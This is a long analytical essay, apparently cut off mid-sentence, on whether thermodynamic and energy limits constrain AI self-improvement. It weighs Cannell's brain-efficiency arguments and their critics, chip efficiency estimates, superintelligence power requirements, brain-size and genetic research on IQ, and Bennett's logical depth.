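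These temperatures are less worrying than they seem, because they assume that heat escapes only by radiation. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of that year, uses 700 watts and has a processor of about 8 square centimetres. Cannell's formula gives it a temperature of nearly 2,000 kelvin, yet processors like it run below the boiling point of water because fans or liquid carry the heat away. Cannell replies that such cooling forces chips to be thin and flat, which limits how many wires can connect them to their memory. This is a real constraint, but engineers already work within it.

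Cannell and Yudkowsky agree about the energy budget. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, Cannell calculates that a millionfold improvement would leave about 1 electronvolt per synaptic event. Yudkowsky's 70 erasures at 0.018 electronvolts each also come to a little over 1. They disagree about whether 1 electronvolt is enough to do the work of a synapse, which Cannell thinks takes thousands.

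### DaemonicSigil's reply

The blogger DaemonicSigil answered Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), arguing that thermodynamics does not require the energy Cannell adds for reliability, precision or wiring.

DaemonicSigil agrees that holding a bit reliably takes far more than the Landauer energy, but argues that a circuit that erases the bit carefully can recover most of it. Only *kT* ln 2 has to leave as heat, however reliable the bit was. Cannell had cited a paper by the engineer Michael Frank for the higher figure, and DaemonicSigil points out that Frank also says in his next section that the energy can be recovered. Cannell answered that ordinary chips and brains do lose all of this energy every time, and that Frank was describing hypothetical machines that don't.

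The gap is widest on precision. Physics does not require multiplication to be analogue. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has at most 16 bits of input to erase, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts at roughly 0.02 electronvolts per bit. Cannell's figure of about 6,000 electronvolts is nearly 20,000 times higher.

Neither number describes a circuit that engineers know how to build cheaply. The lower one assumes that the circuit erases none of its intermediate results and recovers all the energy it deposits. Ho and colleagues estimate that an ordinary 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and that the number grows with the square of the precision, so an 8-bit multiplier would need about 1,200. If a tenth of them switch each time, at 1 electronvolt each, the multiplication takes about 120 electronvolts. That is a fiftieth of Cannell's figure, but it leaves out the wires,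 which he thinks would use most of the energy. It also leaves out storing and adjusting the synapse's strength, which a brain does in the same place.

DaemonicSigil says that moving a bit through a wire has no minimum energy, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals almost without loss, but he considers light waves too long for the fine wiring inside a chip and superconductors too impractical. DaemonicSigil questions whether superconductors are impractical, since some already work in liquid nitrogen, and adds that somebody may invent another method. Cannell's argument about wiring therefore depends on what future engineers will find practical, which makes it much weaker than an argument from the laws of thermodynamics.

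Cannell conceded in the comments that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines that people know how to build. He did not think this hurt his argument, because he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI improves itself within days on ordinary chips. Another commenter replied that an AI able to design much better hardware would also be enough for an intelligence explosion, even if it took longer.

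Yudkowsky's own objection was simpler. A single spike arriving at a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and thousands of ions cross the membrane and have to be pumped back, with each step irreversible. He could not see how this could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that the particles provide the precision, as in his calculation. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain why 10,000-fold redundancy was *necessary*. He seems right on that narrower point, at least for the many synapses whose precision is well below 8 bits, as Cannell acknowledges. At 4 bits, the same rule about random variation requires only 256 particles.

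### A prize for checking the numbers

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's analysis persuasive, offered a prize for examining it in depth. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he said he would reward arguments that advanced the debate and would not rule on who was correct. More than a hundred technical comments followed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners: DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil (one of Ho's co-authors) and a commenter called spxtr. Each received $150, and Cannell contributed part of the money.

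The wire model fared worst. Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that beats Cannell's minimum, and spxtr calculated the loss for one. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a particular rigid coaxial cable, about 0.9 watts turn to heat. The cable can carry roughly 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10. Chips do lose 10 to 100 femtojoules, but spxtr attributes that to engineering constraints. The example refutes the bound but doesn't show how to build a better processor, because a rigid cable would be no use inside a chip.

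Byrnes objected to the tiles because, when a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. The wire never holds a row of separate bits that each have to overwrite the next, so nothing needs erasing and the Landauer limit does not apply. He gives the full exchange in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, where he also says he never thought the question directly mattered for the risks of AI.

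Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman, became "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still valued what Cannell had written about the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy. Cannell's estimate for wires can still hold without the model, since it matches what chips actually use, but it is then an observation about present technology.

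### Two physicists, and computers that run backwards

Joseph Carlsmith had earlier asked two physicists about the Landauer limit while preparing his estimate of the brain's computing power. One of them, Riedel, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, because most of what happens in a brain keeps cells alive rather than computing. Even the nerve signal that makes a leg kick uses far more energy than the message requires, and some cells use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. He also said that no useful computer comes close to the limit, and that getting there looks extraordinarily hard.

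David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), likewise expected neurons to be very far from the limit. The one biological process he had found that gets fairly close is the work of ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions using only about a hundred times the minimum energy. He accepted Carlsmith's ceiling of about 10²² erasures a second for the brain as a first rough estimate, but warned that a rigorous version would be a large research project. The original formula covers a bit with two equally likely states and surroundings at one temperature, and a brain doesn't neatly meet either condition.

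Both men were talking about the absolute limit, so their doubts count much more against the claim that the brain is near the limits of thermodynamics, which Cannell gave up, than against his claim about conventional machines.

They disagreed about reversible computing, which is the main hope of getting below the practical limits. A reversible computer uses only steps it can undo, so it avoids erasing anything. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the idea of designing algorithms this way to Charles Bennett in 1973. Such a machine would solve a problem while keeping all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards. The backward run undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them, leaving only the question and the answer.

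Wolpert doubts that this saves any energy, because reusing the machine means returning it to its starting state, and he thinks the erasing this requires would cancel the gain. Riedel replies that in most interesting calculations the intermediate results are far larger than the question and the answer, so erasing only those two takes little energy. He estimates that Bennett's method makes a calculation two or three times slower. Riedel's argument is stronger in theory, but Cannell lists practical problems that neither physicist resolves. A machine that never erases anything keeps its errors too, so noise builds up, and correcting it takes energy. Riedel also says that reversible logic is pointless while each operation loses thousands of times *kT* for other reasons.

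Another approach is to use thermal noise as part of the calculation. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated such a device and trained it on a standard classification task. It did as well as a simple neural network while running within 40 per cent of the best efficiency that thermodynamics allows for the task. Because this was a simulation of a small machine doing a simple task, it gives little indication of when anyone could run a large model this way, but it does suggest that the theoretical limits have some practical relevance.

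### How much room is left in ordinary chips

For the next few years, the limits of conventional chips matter more than those of thermodynamics. Ho and colleagues estimated these limits without reference to the brain. They added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them, using ranges for how small and simple each part could become and how low its voltage could go. They assumed that chips would continue to lose the energy stored in every transistor. Their range for one switch is about 0.2 to 6 electronvolts, which includes Cannell's figure of 1.

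The central estimate from Ho's group is that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency in AI chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take 21 years. Cannell had put graphics chips between one and two orders of magnitude from their limit, and the group's estimate is a little over two. His claim about conventional hardware therefore holds up fairly well, even though part of his reasoning does not. Whether a 200-fold gain counts as "little room" depends on what one was expecting. It is tiny compared with a million-fold gain, but it would give a developer with one data centre the equivalent of 200.

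Brains and chips are harder to compare. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts the brain's 20 watts at a millionth of a supercomputer's power, but such comparisons leave out how much work each does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) compares operations per joule and finds the brain about 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than current AI hardware.

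*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy use of brains and language models per word rather than per operation. People speak about 200 words a minute, and a brain uses 20 watts, so each word takes about 6 joules. Twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used distinctly less. A rough calculation suggests how a model can use less energy per word even though the chip uses more per operation. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, the brain has between 2 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events in the time it takes to say one word. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per word, at least 50 times fewer.

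The comparison favors the machines in some ways. A speaker's brain is also seeing, listening and keeping the body upright. The models reach their low figures by batching, which means fetching parameters from memory once and using them for many people's requests. A request handled alone uses much more energy per word, whereas a brain is efficient while handling one stream of thought. Reasoning models also write many words that the user never sees. Olin-Ammentorp adds that training takes far more energy than human learning does. Even so, the brain's advantage no longer looks like many orders of magnitude on every task, and the strongest versions of the physical view require an advantage that large.

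### Better algorithms use fewer operations

The argument that energy and heat set the limit has a gap. The Landauer limit restricts how many bits a machine can erase per joule, but how many it has to erase to solve a problem depends on the algorithm. In the earlier example of sorting a million names, one procedure needs 25,000 times fewer comparisons than the other, and it saves energy in about the same proportion on the same chip.

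A brain could run close to the physical limit of efficiency and still use a poor algorithm. An AI that rewrites its own code is looking for a better algorithm. As one commenter pointed out to Cannell, nobody expects new code to change the thermodynamic efficiency of the chip it runs on. Cannell argues separately that the brain's way of learning is also hard to beat, but he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware, and the limits on hardware efficiency are not evidence for it.

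Physics rules out endless improvement in hardware. *Bits per Joule* treats the Landauer limit as a ceiling on how much a system can learn per joule, and argues that even reversible machines cannot exceed it once the energy used to reset them is counted. It also says that today's systems are orders of magnitude below that ceiling, so the ceiling does not directly constrain AI in the near term. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

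### Machines can be bigger than skulls

A person has to carry, feed and cool their brain, and can't add a second one. A data centre doesn't have these limits. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains. Even if its chips were 1,000 times less efficient than brains at the same work, it could do the work of 50,000 brains.

Byrnes made a similar point in terms of money during the contest. A machine with human abilities that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho's group gives for American industry in 2023, that is $2 an hour, well below what a person earns in a rich country. In an older exchange under *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a commenter went further, saying that even a machine 10,000 times less efficient than a brain would cost less to power than a minimum-wage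 worker earns in many countries. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that machine would use $20 of electricity an hour, so the claim holds only if power is much cheaper. Somewhere between $2 and $20 an hour, efficiency starts to affect which jobs an AI can do profitably.

In 2023 electricity was a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cannell agreed that the supply of chips was a far tighter limit than energy. He also calculated that all the world's power, which he put at just under 5 terawatts, could run about 250 million machines using 20 kilowatts each. He meant this as a limit, but if each machine worked as a tireless researcher, there would be many times more researchers than the world has now. Energy matters more for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

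*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) argues that if computing worldwide keeps growing faster than exponentially, no improvement in hardware will stop waste heat from building up on Earth. Quantum computers would not help, because they have to work at about 0.015 kelvin, and even an ideal refrigerator needs some 20,000 joules of work to pump one joule from that temperature to a warm room. The conclusion follows if the growth continues, since any steady exponential growth eventually reaches such a limit. But a limit on the total amount of computing on Earth does not determine how quickly AI could improve before reaching it.

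### Would a superintelligence need more power than the world has?

The boldest claim for the physical view is that superintelligence is out of reach because no country could power it. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, multiply four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *f* is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, *G* is the number of brains the machine has to match, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them. They use 12 watts for a brain's power, 2.7 × 10¹³ for *f*, and the world's population of 8 billion for *G*. They set *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the sun's output. Surpassing a single person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

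Nearly everything depends on *f*, and Stiefel and Coggan did not get it from AI. They took it from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in biological detail, down to its molecules. Simulating 10 million mouse neurons for one second took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. They scaled this up to a human brain, compared the result with 12 watts, and multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. (Their intermediate ratio of 9 × 10⁸ also looks about four times too high, since they arrive at 2.7 gigawatts for the scaled-up simulation, which is 2.3 × 10⁸ times 12 watts.)

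But simulating an object in detail takes far more computing than doing what the object does. Simulating the current through every transistor of a pocket calculator is an enormous task compared with adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They reply, without supporting measurements, that any machine with human intelligence must carry out the same amount of computation as a brain in some form, that greatly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", and that even a thousandfold saving would not be enough.

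This forecast can be checked against the AI systems of 2026. If *f* were 2.7 × 10¹³, a one-gigawatt site could do the work of about three millionths of a human brain, or 300,000 neurons, while a honeybee has around a million. Yet AI systems now prove new mathematical theorems and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the sites that run them draw gigawatts at most. Sites with less capacity than an insect's brain could not do this work, so the value of *f* must be too high, even though Stiefel and Coggan exclude success in limited fields from human-level intelligence and today's systems still lack some human abilities, especially physical ones.

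The equation is reasonable and can take more realistic values. The table below keeps Stiefel and Coggan's 12 watts and factor of 3, but replaces *f* with the two ends of the range in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. The middle row uses a figure from *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint of the same argument. In it, they assumed that about 1 per cent of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing so, equivalent to 8 million full-time brains.

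| Brains to surpass threefold | Chips 30 times less efficient | Chips 3,000 times less efficient | Stiefel and Coggan's *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1 kilowatts | 108 kilowatts | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts |
| 8 million | 8.6 gigawatts | 860 gigawatts | 7.8 × 10²¹ watts |
| 8 billion | 8.6 terawatts | 860 terawatts | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts |

Even at the most favourable efficiency, a machine that out-computed everyone on Earth combined would need about seven times the 1.2 terawatts of American generating capacity in 2022, so the argument holds for a machine of that size. But a superintelligence would not have to repeat the thinking of 8 billion people, most of whom solve the same problems as their neighbours. A machine that out-computed one person threefold would need no more power than one electric kettle at the low end of the range and a few dozen at the high end. These figures also assume that the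 machine needs as many operations as a brain for the same thought, and a better algorithm would lower them all.

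## What separates clever people from less clever ones

Clever people do not seem to need more energy to think. In the late 1980s, researchers scanned people's brains during a reasoning test and found that higher scorers used less energy than lower scorers. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* (Genç, Fraenz and colleagues, 2018) reports that several later studies supported this finding. According to the popular argument, clever people do not need much bigger brains either, and their ability comes from small differences in configuration. Researchers can now check both claims using large studies of brains and genes.

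Most of this research measures intelligence with IQ tests. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores 145 or more. The scale only ranks people against each other, so a score of 145 does not mean 45 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100.

### Brain volume and test scores

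On average, cleverer people have slightly larger brains. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples, totalling more than 26,000 people whose brains were scanned while they were alive, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ in healthy people. A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that each predicts the other exactly.

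Other estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence run from about 0.2 to 0.4. Some early ones were higher, because small samples often give extreme results by chance and striking results are easier to publish. The first study of healthy men to use magnetic resonance imaging, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in a sample of 20. In the combined data, published results averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21. The correlation was also higher in samples that took the best tests of general intelligence (0.31) than in those that took good ones (0.19). Some researchers adjust for samples in which everybody has similar scores, because a narrow range lowers the measured correlation. A method that includes this adjustment gave 0.29 instead of 0.24.

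Gignac and Bates had earlier adjusted the results and relied on the best tests, and they estimated the true correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable ways of selecting and combining their larger dataset, and none gave more than 0.37.

A single large sample avoids mixing different tests and scanners. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used brain scans of 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 from a large British health study. All of them had taken at least one of four short tests, though fewer than half had taken all four. The correlation between brain volume and general intelligence was 0.276, with a margin of error of about 0.024. Earlier analyses of the same project relied on one of the four tests and found a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.19, so studies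 disagree partly because some measured intelligence better than others.

### What a correlation of 0.24 amounts to

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one quantity that the other accounts for. The square of 0.24 is 0.058, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ. Among people whose brains all had the same volume, the standard deviation of IQ would be 14.6 points instead of 15.

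With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, a brain one standard deviation larger than average is associated with 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 more IQ points. For size alone to account for an IQ of 145, which is 45 points above average, the brain would have to be 45 / 3.6 = 12.5 standard deviations larger than average. In the sample that Cox and colleagues used, brain volume averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111. Such a brain would therefore have a volume of about 2,560 cubic centimetres, more than twice the average. Even if the correlation were 0.40, the brain would have to be about 2,000 cubic centimetres.

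With a correlation of 0.24 between IQ and brain volume, people with an IQ of 145 have brains that are on average only 0.72 standard deviations larger than other people's, a difference of 80 cubic centimetres or 7 per cent. The popular argument is therefore nearly right about size. Very clever people get most of their advantage from something that barely shows in brain volume.

A comparison of men and women supports the same conclusion. Men's brains are larger by about 1.4 standard deviations, which at 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation would give men a lead of 5 points. But Cox and colleagues cite studies that found little or no difference in average intelligence, so something else about the brain must make up for the difference in volume.

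That something could still be a form of scale, because brain volume is an imperfect guide to the number of neurons. Suppose volume and neuron count correlate at only 0.5, and volume correlates with IQ only because larger brains tend to have more neurons. Neuron count would then correlate with IQ at 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.48 and account for 23 per cent of the variance in IQ. Nobody can count the neurons in a living person, so the true figure is unknown. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, think that volume tracks neuron count fairly closely, which would make the correction smaller.

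### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

The correlation between brain size and intelligence might not be causal. Some parents may give their children both better food, which helps the brain to grow, and better schooling, which raises test scores. Mate choice could also produce the correlation. If clever people tended to have children with large-headed people, their descendants would inherit genes for both traits, even if neither trait affected the other.

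Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because siblings share parents and usually a home. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so mate choice cannot explain why the sibling with the larger brain tends to be cleverer. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain size and intelligence among 1,022 people, after allowing for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698, the figure for head circumference was 0.19. Something that affects only one sibling, such as an illness in infancy, could still reduce both brain size and intelligence.

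Genes offer a way to test whether larger brains make people cleverer. If they do, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence, but a variant could raise intelligence without changing the size of the brain. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, report this pattern. The 24 places in the genome with the clearest effect on brain volume all affected intelligence in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of the 243 places with the clearest effect on intelligence, only 151, or 62 per cent, affected brain volume in the same direction.

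Lee and Morris conclude the link between brain volume and intelligence is probably causal, but warn that the first result weakens as larger studies include more places in the genome. They suspect volume is a proxy for the real cause, which may be the number of neurons in critical brain regions.

The second result also gives a rough idea of how many variants affect intelligence through brain size. If variants that act through brain volume always match in direction, and the others match half the time, then 59 of the 243, or about a quarter, act through volume. Noise in the data could hide some of the matches, but most of the variants appear to raise intelligence in some other way.

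### Sparser dendrites or larger ones

Broader measurements of the whole brain still leave most of the variance in intelligence unexplained. Cox and colleagues combined several measures of the brain's grey and white matter, which together accounted for 5.4 per cent of the variance in middle-aged people and 13.6 per cent in older ones. Deary and colleagues think the scans of older people probably pick up more damage from ageing. Some studies that map connections across the brain have accounted for more, with 20 per cent in one sample of 884 young adults and 40 per cent in another of 296, but these results still need repeating.

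Genç and colleagues looked at finer structure. They scanned 259 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, then repeated the analysis on 498 people from the American Human Connectome Project. Their method tracks how water moves through tissue. The neurons' branches (dendrites and axons) restrict that movement. The pattern therefore gives an estimate of how densely they fill the cortex and how many different directions they point in. The correlations with scores on a reasoning test were:

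| | 259 adults | 498 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Density of branches | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Spread of directions | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Volume of the cortex | +0.20 | +0.19 |

Higher scorers had more cortex, but the branches in it were sparser and more orderly. Genç's team suggests this reflects pruning. A growing brain forms far more connections than it keeps, and a brain that removes the unhelpful ones may pass on signals with less noise and energy. The effects are small, since even a correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance.

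*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) compared patients' neurons with their IQ scores. Surgeons treating epilepsy and brain tumours sometimes remove healthy-looking cortex to reach diseased tissue beneath it. The researchers collected such tissue from 46 patients, kept it alive and recorded from single cells. Patients with higher IQs had larger neurons, with a correlation of 0.51 between IQ and total dendrite length (72 neurons from 25 patients). Their neurons also produced faster electrical signals, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.46 (129 neurons from 31 patients). During repeated firing, signals kept 84 per cent of their initial speed in patients with IQs above 100 and 74 per cent in the rest.

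In computer models of the 72 cells, those with longer dendrites could follow faster changes in their input. The largest kept up with signals that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones failed at about 200.

A correlation of 0.51 would account for about a quarter of the variance, far more than brain volume does. But with only 25 patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.75. The researchers usually had two or three neurons from each person, all from one part of the temporal lobe. Most of the patients took epilepsy drugs. Their IQs averaged 90 and ranged from 62 to 125, so the sample included nobody of exceptional ability. The researchers found no sign that the illness explained the results, but they could easily have missed one in a sample this small. Miller and Sherwood (2019) point out in *What single neurons can tell us* that such features of single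 neurons leave most of the variation in IQ unexplained.

The measurements in these two studies conflict less than they seem to. Genç's team estimated how much branching there is in a given volume of cortex, while Goriounova's team measured the total length of each cell's dendrites. If one person's neurons each have 10 millimetres of dendrite and take up one unit of space, and another's have 14 millimetres and take up 1.6 units, the second person has larger neurons but a lower density of dendrite, 8.75 millimetres per unit instead of 10. Goriounova and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. The interpretations are harder to reconcile, because Genç's team thinks clever people have smaller, less branched dendrites, and Goriounova's team found the opposite in surgical tissue. The surgical study measured dendrites directly, but in far fewer people. Researchers would need both measurements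 from the same patients to settle the matter.

Neither result is straightforward evidence for algorithm, and nobody has shown that clever people's neurons follow a better learning rule. Longer dendrites add material and room for more synapses, so they count as scale even when the brain is no larger. Faster signals are more like better components. Pruning fits the popular argument better because it changes a brain's organisation without adding anything to it. But pruning depends partly on experience, so a well-pruned cortex could be a result of learning as well as a cause of it.

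### The broken rocket car

Grace uses an analogy to offer another explanation for why similar brains differ so much in ability. Someone has a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is building another car, which is still slower than the slowest of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, the owner expects the new one to be racing soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

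Comparing cars only by speed ignores why the slow ones are slow. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank contains nearly all the design work of a fast car, and a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. Engineers took about two centuries to get from the first car that could match the broken one's speed to a working rocket car. Similarly, a less able person's brain may be a flawed copy of an excellent design, while an AI that performs equally badly may have no such design to repair. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody expected AI to reach human ability soon after it outperformed a dead brain.

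She also argues that evolution would produce a wide range of ability however hard the brain was to improve. Children are born with new mutations, and natural selection removes the harmful ones slowly, so they accumulate until they are removed as fast as they arise. As an invented example, suppose each child gets half a new brain-impairing mutation on average, and each such mutation reduces reproductive success by 1 per cent. People will then carry 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 of them on average. If chance alone determines how many each person carries, the standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7. If each mutation costs 2 IQ points, the standard deviation of IQ is 14 points, nearly all of the real spread. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

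### What the genes show

Genetic differences account for enough of the variation in intelligence to make Grace's explanation possible. Deary and colleagues put the genetic share at about half across all ages, and at 70 per cent or slightly more in some samples of adults. Part of that share may come from parents' genes affecting how they raise their children. Schooling, health and other experience could contribute to the rest.

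Some mutations lower intelligence by damaging a single gene. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, analysed the genes of about 455,000 people in UK Biobank. People who carried more of the rare mutations that cut a protein short had lower reasoning scores, slower reactions and less education. The link between damage and worse results stood out in eight genes. A damaged copy of *KDM5B* lowered reasoning scores by 0.55 standard deviations, or about 8 IQ points. For *RC3H2* the figure was about 17 points, though only 16 people with that kind of damage had taken the test.

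*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) studied 76,783 people without schizophrenia, autism or an intellectual disability. Those with damaging mutations in genes that rarely tolerate them still had lower general intelligence than the others.

But each of these mutations is too rare to explain much of the ordinary range. Only 79 of the 159,026 people who took the reasoning test had the damaged *KDM5B*, so it accounts for about 0.015 per cent of the variance. Many rare mutations together could account for much more.

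Common variants have much smaller effects, but there are many more of them. Three studies in 2018, each with roughly 250,000 to 300,000 people, found between 148 and 205 regions of the genome that affect intelligence. Scores that add up these effects predicted 4 to 7 per cent of the variance in new samples. Part of this predictive power comes from family background. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, which covers 178,076 siblings, reports smaller effects on cognitive ability within families than in the population. But Lee and Morris cite a study in which a genetic score kept about 80 per cent of its effect on IQ after researchers allowed for the parents' genes, so most of its predictive power seems to be causal.

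These findings count against Yudkowsky's suggestion that a few "engine tweaks" separate Einstein from the village idiot. If one common variant made a large difference, studies of this size should have found it. The findings do not settle whether the common variants are faults. Selection tends to remove seriously harmful variants before they become common, so common ones must be only mildly harmful, harmless or useful in some other way. According to Deary and colleagues, variants associated with higher intelligence also tend to be associated with better health and longer life, as Grace's explanation would predict if some people are simply better built. But the same variants are associated with a slightly higher risk of autism and anorexia, which suggests that some involve trade-offs.

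### Faults and dials

Grace concedes that her argument would be weaker if the harm a mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing an improvement. Common genetic variants give defenders of the popular argument a good reply. Breaking a gene is much easier than inventing one, but many common variants seem to affect how active a gene is in the brain, and raising a gene's activity is no harder than lowering it. If clever people owe much of their advantage to thousands of slightly better levels of gene activity, then a working design can improve a great deal without any new invention.

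Even if faults explain all the differences in intelligence between people, the human design may be much better than any living person's brain. In the invented example, someone with an IQ of 142 would still carry about 29 harmful mutations, and someone with none would score 200 with a brain of ordinary size. That assumes the effects keep adding up far beyond what researchers have observed, and they might not. Still, Grace's explanation allows for brains much cleverer than Gauss's made of the same amount of material.

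Both replies start from a design that already works. An AI that performs like a dull person might have a good design with badly chosen settings. Its developers could then take it through the human range quickly by adjusting those settings. Or it might have a poor design that they have already tuned well, and they would need new ideas to improve it further. The two systems could get the same score on every test, and the differences between people do not show which kind developers are more likely to build.

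## What it costs to find a good configuration

A serious objection to the configuration view is that somebody has to find the good configuration, whether that means new ideas or only better settings. A good brain contains no more material than a bad one, but almost every way of arranging that material would be useless, so finding one that works takes search. Search takes computing, and computing takes energy and time on every machine that engineers know how to build. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have to search on the same chips that do its other work. If finding good configurations takes enough computing, calling intelligence "mere configuration" leaves out most of the resources needed to produce it.

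In the worst case, the only way to find a good configuration is blind guessing, as with a machine that works only if every switch is in the right position. A computer that used all the sun's power and ran at the Landauer limit, erasing one bit per guess, could try every setting of about 181 switches in a year. With ten more switches it would need about a thousand years, and a human brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses.

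Now suppose the machine runs slightly better whenever one more switch is right. There are as many possible settings as before, but 181 tries are enough, because each try settles one switch. So the number of tries a search takes depends mainly on how much each failure reveals. Engineers can train neural networks with billions of parameters because the training program calculates at every step whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error. The search method is itself an algorithm, and a better one makes every later search take less work.

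### Crystals, noise and brains

Neither order nor complexity alone makes an arrangement useful. A salt crystal is highly ordered, but its description is short because the same block of atoms repeats in every direction. A list of a million coin tosses is as complex as a list of that length can be, since it has no description much shorter than itself, but it is useless. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that prints the object. By that measure, a brain with its synapses set at random would be at least as complex as Gauss's.

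In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which separates brains from both crystals and noise. It is roughly the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description. The crystal's program is short, and the program for the coin tosses is long but only prints a list. Both finish quickly, so both objects are shallow. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them after working through the first million. They may therefore be deep, though nobody has proved it, because a faster method might exist.

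Bennett gave an exact version in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than necessary. Each unnecessary bit is like an unexplained coincidence and halves the plausibility of a quick origin. With 20 such bits, a quick origin is about as likely as tossing 20 heads in a row, which is about one in a million.

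Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. This gives the objection a mathematical form. If an excellent mind is a deep object, even a clever process is unlikely to produce it quickly from a shallow starting point.

The law is less restrictive than it sounds, because an AI would start from existing programs, trained models and human writing, which all came out of long searches and so are not shallow. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to produce. A good learning algorithm would fit that description.

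Depth also measures the quickest plausible route to an object, which may be much shorter than its actual history. An old rock can be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful past. So the brain's long history does not prove that engineers need a long search. Depth makes the objection precise but does not supply a number, because proving that an object is deep can take exponential effort and no method can prove that an object is shallow.

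### Storing a brain and finding one

The cost of storing a configuration is easier to calculate. Suppose that recording a brain means recording the strength of each of its 10¹⁴ synapses to 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 levels. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 63 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the least energy that writing them could take is

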